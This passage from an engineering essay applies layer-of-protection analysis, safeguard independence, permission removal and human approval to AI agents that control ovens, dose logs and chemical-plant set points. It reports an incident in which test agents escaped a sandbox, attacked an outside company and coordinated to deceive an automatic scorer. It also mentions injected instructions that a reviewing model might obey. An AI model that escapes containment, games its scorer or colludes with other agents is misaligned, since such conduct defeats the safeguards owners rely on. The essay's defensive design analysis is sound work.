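In Lundteigen's example, a tank's existing protections still allow a dangerous overpressure once in 833 years, but the limit is once in 10,000 years. The engineers add a shutdown function that fails one time in 20, which reduces the frequency to once in 16,667 years.

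The same calculation works for Case C. Suppose the agent sends a dangerous set point once a year, nothing else causes this kind of accident, and the owner will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The other numbers are also invented:

| Protection | Chance that it fails | Frequency of the danger after this protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Once a year |
| The controller rejects values outside a fixed range | 1 in 10 | Once in 10 years |
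| The shutdown system stops the reactor | 1 in 200 | Once in 2,000 years |
| A mechanical valve releases the pressure | 1 in 10 | Once in 20,000 years |

The expected rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.00005 explosions a year, which just meets the target. The shutdown system needs SIL 2 instead of the SIL 4 it would need on its own. The owner does not have to understand the agent's model, but does need good evidence that dangerous set points occur no more than once a year.

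The range check's failure probability can be set no lower than 1 in 10 because the check is part of the ordinary control system. Lundteigen explains that analysts cannot claim a lower probability for such a system, since that would make it more reliable than the minimum for a safety function. If the control system itself caused the problem, it gets no credit as a safeguard. It is debatable whether an agent that sends commands to the control system counts as part of it. An analyst who thought so would give the range check a failure probability of 1, and the calculated explosion frequency would rise to once in 2,000 years, ten times the limit.

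Someone also has to choose the tolerable frequency. The offshore oil and gas industry often uses once in 10,000 years for the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, and once in 100,000 years for each individual event that could cause such a loss.

The choice is less obvious for a home. Suppose an assistant leaves the oven on in an empty house twice a year, and a heat cut-off fails one time in 1,000. In one home, both would happen together once every 500 years on average, which might seem acceptable, but among a million customers it would happen 2,000 times a year. Not every case would start a fire, but a regulator could reasonably demand a better cut-off.

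Standards differ on whether such safeguards lower the agent's class. IEC 62304 allows it, but the US military standard keeps software that could kill someone at an index of 1 even when independent mechanisms have time to act. Either way, the safeguard performs a safety function, so someone has to test and maintain it. If the owner stopped testing the shutdown system, they could no longer justify a lower class for the agent.

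### What makes a safeguard independent

Analysts can multiply the probabilities only if the protections fail independently. In Lundteigen's example, the added shutdown function opens valves electronically to release the tank's contents. A mechanical valve already does a similar job, so a single software fault cannot disable both.

An agent can undermine independence in ways that an ordinary controller usually cannot:

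- **It can change the safeguard's settings.** If the agent's account can alter both the permitted range and the pressure at which the shutdown system acts, one bad decision can defeat both. In the example above, only the mechanical valve would remain, and the plant could expect an explosion every ten years.
- **It uses the same information.** If the agent and the shutdown system read the same faulty pressure sensor, the agent may raise the pressure while the shutdown system detects nothing wrong.
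- **Another AI model does the checking.** A second model that reviews the agent's commands may read the same hidden instruction and obey it too, especially if both agents run on the same underlying model.
- **It can act while the safeguard is off.** Engineers sometimes have to take a safety function out of service. Lundteigen writes that other measures must then take its place and that staff must monitor them. An agent that does not know about the repair could change a set point in the middle of it.

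A useful test of a protection is whether it would still work if someone who wanted to cause the accident took control of the agent. A mechanical relief valve would, because no software command can change it, but a rule in the agent's instructions would not.

Agents have defeated safeguards even when nobody was attacking the system. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an offline sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated also exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

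The sandbox was supposed to contain the agents whatever they did. An analyst who estimated its probability of failure from accidental faults would have badly underestimated the risk. The messages are also a reason to doubt any design in which several agents check one another, since agents that can communicate may not fail independently.

### Removing the permission

Safeguards make an accident less frequent, but limiting the agent's permissions can remove the cause. If the agent cannot turn on the oven, the first number in the LOPA calculation is zero and the remaining probabilities do not matter. Limiting permissions also follows ISO/IEC's order of priorities, in which makers change the design before adding protective devices.

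Many tools can lose their dangerous half and stay useful:

| Tool | Permission removed | What the agent can still do | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven (Case A) | Turning it on | Turn it off and report that it is on | The family relies on a wrong report that it is off |
| Front-door lock (Case A) | Unlocking | Lock the door | Someone without a key is locked out in the cold |
| Heating (Case A) | Going below 16°C | Adjust the temperature above that | The boiler breaks down and the agent does not report it |
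| Dose log (Case B) | Deleting or changing past entries | Add new entries | The agent never records a dose |
| Set points (Case C) | Changing them | Recommend new values | Staff copy a bad recommendation |

The analysis is worth repeating after removing a permission because the dangers in the last column remain. Most are less severe or less likely, but a bad recommendation at a chemical plant could still kill someone.

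The strength of the limit depends on where it is enforced. If an oven starts only when someone presses a button on its front, no message can start it. A temperature limit in the hub's software is weaker, because the software has to work every time and an agent with administrator access could change the limit. The assessor should treat a software limit as a protection that can fail. The assessor also has to check for other ways the agent could control the oven, such as through a browser logged in to the oven maker's website.

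Removing a permission makes the product less useful, and some customers buy a home assistant so that dinner is warm when they get home. Industrial safety weighs such losses under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which Lundteigen traces to British law. An owner in the middle region of risk keeps adding measures until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit. Withdrawing a software permission sacrifices little except convenience, so it would usually be one of the first measures to take.

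Permissions are also much easier to check than reliability. An assessor can sign in with the agent's account and try to unlock the door. If it stays locked, the lower class holds as long as the permissions stay the same.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

An owner who does not want to remove a permission usually compromises by letting the agent propose actions for a person to approve. How much this helps depends on whether the person notices the agent's mistakes.

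Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes the best case for counting the combined reliability of people and AI. Radpour considers an AI system that helps laboratory workers notice hazards. If a worker notices 80% of hazards, the AI notices 70%, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If the worker is tired on a night shift and notices only half, together they miss 15%. These are projections, but Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

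The calculation depends on independent mistakes, and Radpour considers uncritical deference to the AI the most dangerous situation. Some simple arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose the worker acts on every correct warning but pays less attention when the AI is silent:

| Share of the AI's missed hazards that the worker notices | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6% |
| 40% | 18% |
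| 20% | 24% |

In the last row, the worker would do better without the AI, since the worker alone would miss only 20% of hazards. The break-even point is about one in three.

People sometimes trust AI more than its accuracy justifies. Radpour discusses a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues in which no model reached 70% accuracy at identifying laboratory hazards, while more than 30% of the researchers surveyed had moderate to high trust in the models' suggestions. People using a model can also do much worse than the model alone, as they did in the medical study by Bean and colleagues.

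None of these figures measures how often users approve a dangerous command without reading it. In Radpour's example, the AI checks a person's work, whereas an approver checks the AI's work, often using only the agent's own description. Syed and colleagues name approval fatigue and automation bias as the characteristic problems of agents that keep a person involved.

The number of requests probably matters a great deal. If the assistant in Case A asks for approval 20 times a day, the family sees 7,300 requests a year, of which perhaps five are dangerous. If it asks only about the lock and the oven, the family might see 700, and each is more likely to deserve attention. Asking about every action would also make the agent much less useful. Syed and colleagues define agentic AI partly by how much less often people check the system than it acts.

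In a LOPA calculation, a person who caught 80% of dangerous commands would have a failure probability of 1 in 5, which is worse than the 1 in 10 that analysts allow for an ordinary control system. A tired approver who caught only half would be worse still. Human approval is therefore a weak layer of protection, though it can be worth adding to stronger ones.

A maker could measure the real figure by mixing harmless but obviously wrong requests with the genuine ones and counting how many users approve them. It could also make the approval step more reliable in several ways:

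- Ordinary code, not the agent, writes the request from the actual command. Otherwise an agent could ask to lock the door while preparing to unlock it.
- The user can check the request against something other than the agent, such as a camera or a separate thermometer.
- Nothing happens until the user answers. Under the alternative, in which the action goes ahead unless someone cancels it, a user who is asleep has approved everything.

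Conventional plants already use people in roughly this way. Lundteigen's analysis of an overpressure hazard lists an operator's response to an alarm as an additional measure. This response works best when the operator knows what to do and the alarm has its own sensor, so that the operator does not need to rely on the controller that caused the problem.

### Human approval and the formal class

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human approval has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The draft's reason, as Arthur Cox explains, is that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or the area in which it is meant to operate. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a manager approves every ranking. Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight.

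If human oversight lowered the class, a provider could escape the duty to make oversight effective just by promising that someone would be there. It would also remove much of the list, since many of the listed uses concern decisions that a judge, an official or a manager formally makes anyway.

Engineering standards can assign a lower class when a person has control. The US military standard gives a less demanding index to software whose commands a person must complete, and NHTSA gave a lower class to a steering hazard that the driver could easily correct. This makes sense for physical equipment, because a person who closes a valve in time prevents the accident.

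The military standard allows this credit only with an independent backup, and NHTSA's analysis allows it only with a design that keeps the driver engaged. An agent developer who wants similar credit should have to show that users notice bad requests, and show it again after a year of use.

The Commission's approach also has a drawback. A system gets the same class whether its provider builds an excellent approval step or adds a button that people press without reading what they are approving, so classification gives providers no reason to build a better one. The quality of the approval step matters only later, when someone assesses whether the provider has complied with Article 14.

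Approval should count least in Case B. The user approves every dose by deciding whether to swallow it, but she asks the assistant about today's tablet because she does not remember. Unless she has something like a dated pill box, she has no independent way to tell that an answer is wrong.
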